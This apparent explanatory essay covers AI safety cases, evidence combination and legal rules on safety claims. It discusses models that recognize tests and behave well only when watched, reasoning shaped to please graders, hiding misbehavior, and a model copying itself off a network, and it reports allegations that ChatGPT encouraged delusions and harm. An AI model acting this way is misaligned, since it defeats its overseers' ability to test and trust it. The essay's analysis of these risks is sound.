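Anthropic was right to change the rating even though it found no harm. The February rating depended on the filters covering all the traffic they were meant to cover, and they didn't. Anthropic also concluded that other similar gaps were now more likely to exist.

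Ratings in words can also hide changes in risk. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) rates the risk from a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, as very low but higher than for earlier models, so "very low" covers at least two levels of risk. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes situations to low, citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

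Numerical estimates of such risks are partly guesswork, but critics can dispute them more specifically than they could the words "very low". One estimate in the August report, which concerns new biological weapons, is a 5 to 20 percent chance per decade that someone who has developed such a weapon uses it or lets it escape. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, argues that this figure is far too low, especially for accidental release.

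### How a safety case combines evidence

Anthropic's argument about sabotage is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) describes AMLAS, a method for writing safety cases for machine learning. AMLAS requires a hazard analysis, a data management plan, and evidence that the system works reliably under real operating conditions.

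Suppose a deployer wants to claim that the file-deleting agent will almost never destroy a file its user needs. No single kind of evidence is enough, but several together might be:

- A proof establishes that the access program rejects every deletion outside one folder.
- A security review finds no other route from the agent to the disk.
- Tests put an upper bound on wrong deletions inside the folder.
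- Regular drills confirm that staff can restore deleted files from a backup.

The first two claims must both be true for the agent to be confined to the folder, so their chances of being wrong add up. If there is a 1 percent chance that the proof describes the program wrongly and a 3 percent chance that the review missed a route, the chance that the agent can get outside the folder is at most 4 percent. This limit holds whether or not the two mistakes are related.

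With the backup, a file is lost only if the agent wrongly deletes it and the backup also fails. As with the chatbot and its filter, the deployer can multiply the two failure rates only if the failures are independent, and they won't be if the agent can reach the backup and delete both copies. The safety case therefore needs evidence that the agent can't reach the backup.

Independence also matters when several pieces of evidence bear on the same question. Suppose an acceptable model always passes a certain kind of test and an unsafe model passes a third of the time. One pass has a likelihood ratio of 1/3, and three passes on independent tests have a ratio of 1/27. A deployer who started at even odds would then put the chance that the model is unsafe at 3.6 percent.

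Now suppose that a third of unsafe models recognize every test and behave well, while the rest fail every time. An unsafe model still passes any single test a third of the time, but one that passes the first will pass all the others. Three passes now have a ratio of 1/3, the same as one, and the chance that the model is unsafe is 25 percent. A hundred more tests of this kind would not change that. Evidence from a different source, such as an inspection of the model's internal activity, could lower it. If an unsafe model would also pass the inspection a third of the time, and models that recognize tests are no more likely to pass it than other unsafe models, a pass would lower the chance to 10 percent.

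Kaur makes the same point with a theorem from information theory, the data processing inequality. If a model recognizes when it is being tested and uses the same strategy in every test, every result depends on that strategy. However many tests there are, their results can't reveal more about the model's safety than the strategy does.

The first claim in Anthropic's August safety case is that its models are unlikely to be good at hiding misbehavior. Many of the other claims depend on it, because Anthropic treats the lack of observed misbehavior as evidence that there is little of it. As thezvi points out, Anthropic accepts that many of these claims would fail if the first were false.

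Part of the evidence for the first claim is that the models write down their reasoning on hard problems, where people and monitors can read it. But Anthropic found that some of this reasoning had accidentally influenced the rewards in training, including in 5.1 percent of the affected kind of training episodes for Mythos Preview. Such training can teach a model to write reasoning that scores well with its grader. Thezvi concludes that people can rely less on these models' written reasoning, which would weaken several parts of the safety case.

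Anthropic also uses its own models as assessors. For the February report, it had Claude Opus 4.5 check whether any of its training tasks might encourage a model to seek power, and Opus 4.5 scored none above 18 out of 100. In August, Mythos 5 reviewed the draft report. According to The Next Web, it criticized one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports", and Anthropic published the criticism. Such criticism is useful because people can check it. Reassurance from a model is much weaker evidence, since a flaw that Anthropic's models share could affect both the assessor and the model it assesses.

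The safety case is stronger where the evidence doesn't depend on how a model behaves. For example, Anthropic limits how much data can leave its network, which makes it harder for a model to copy itself to an outside computer. The limit works the same way whether or not the model is honest, although somebody still has to check that it is switched on.

### What the law asks for

In the United States, advertisers must have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before they make it. The Federal Trade Commission explains in its *Policy Statement Regarding Advertising Substantiation* (1984) that the evidence they need depends on factors such as the type of product, the harm a false claim could do, and what experts in the field consider reasonable. A company that claims a particular level of evidence, for example with the words "tests prove", must have at least that level.

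The rule affects how a company can describe a chatbot's failure rate, though it doesn't set an acceptable one. "Fails on fewer than one in 387,000 requests" is an objective claim, so the company needs the test results before it publishes the advertisement. Because the claim states a rate, the company knows what evidence to collect. The company also needs evidence for "safe" if customers would understand the word as a factual statement about risk, but what to collect is less clear because the word doesn't specify which failures it covers or how rare they have to be.

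The European Union's AI Act addresses the risk itself as well as the advertising. Its strictest requirements for ordinary products apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess whether people can repay a loan. Article 9 requires the company that puts such a system on the market to reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible and to judge the remaining risk acceptable, both for each hazard and overall. The company must also test the system against measures and probability thresholds that it set in advance.

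The Act thus requires that risk be both reduced and kept to an acceptable level, but it doesn't require proof that failures are absent. A rate-reduction claim alone wouldn't be enough, because a risk can fall a lot and still be unacceptable. An upper-bound claim fits the requirement better, but the Act gives no number for "acceptable". Zhou finds the same gap in guidance on medical AI, where regulators describe what companies must demonstrate but not how to test it.

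Most of these duties were originally due to begin on August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2, 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit, and until August 2, 2028 for AI inside products that other EU safety laws cover. The museum chatbot would probably not count as high-risk, but a company that used the same model to rank job applicants would have to meet the requirements once they apply.

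On October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, as Florida had done in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The complaints describe a chatbot that encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replies that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on industry-wide policies.

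The states object to a general assurance of safety, which individual cases of serious harm can call into question. OpenAI replies by comparing itself with other companies. To support that comparison, it would need results for its competitors' chatbots on the same tests. Even then, ChatGPT could have the best protections in the industry and still be unsafe for some children.
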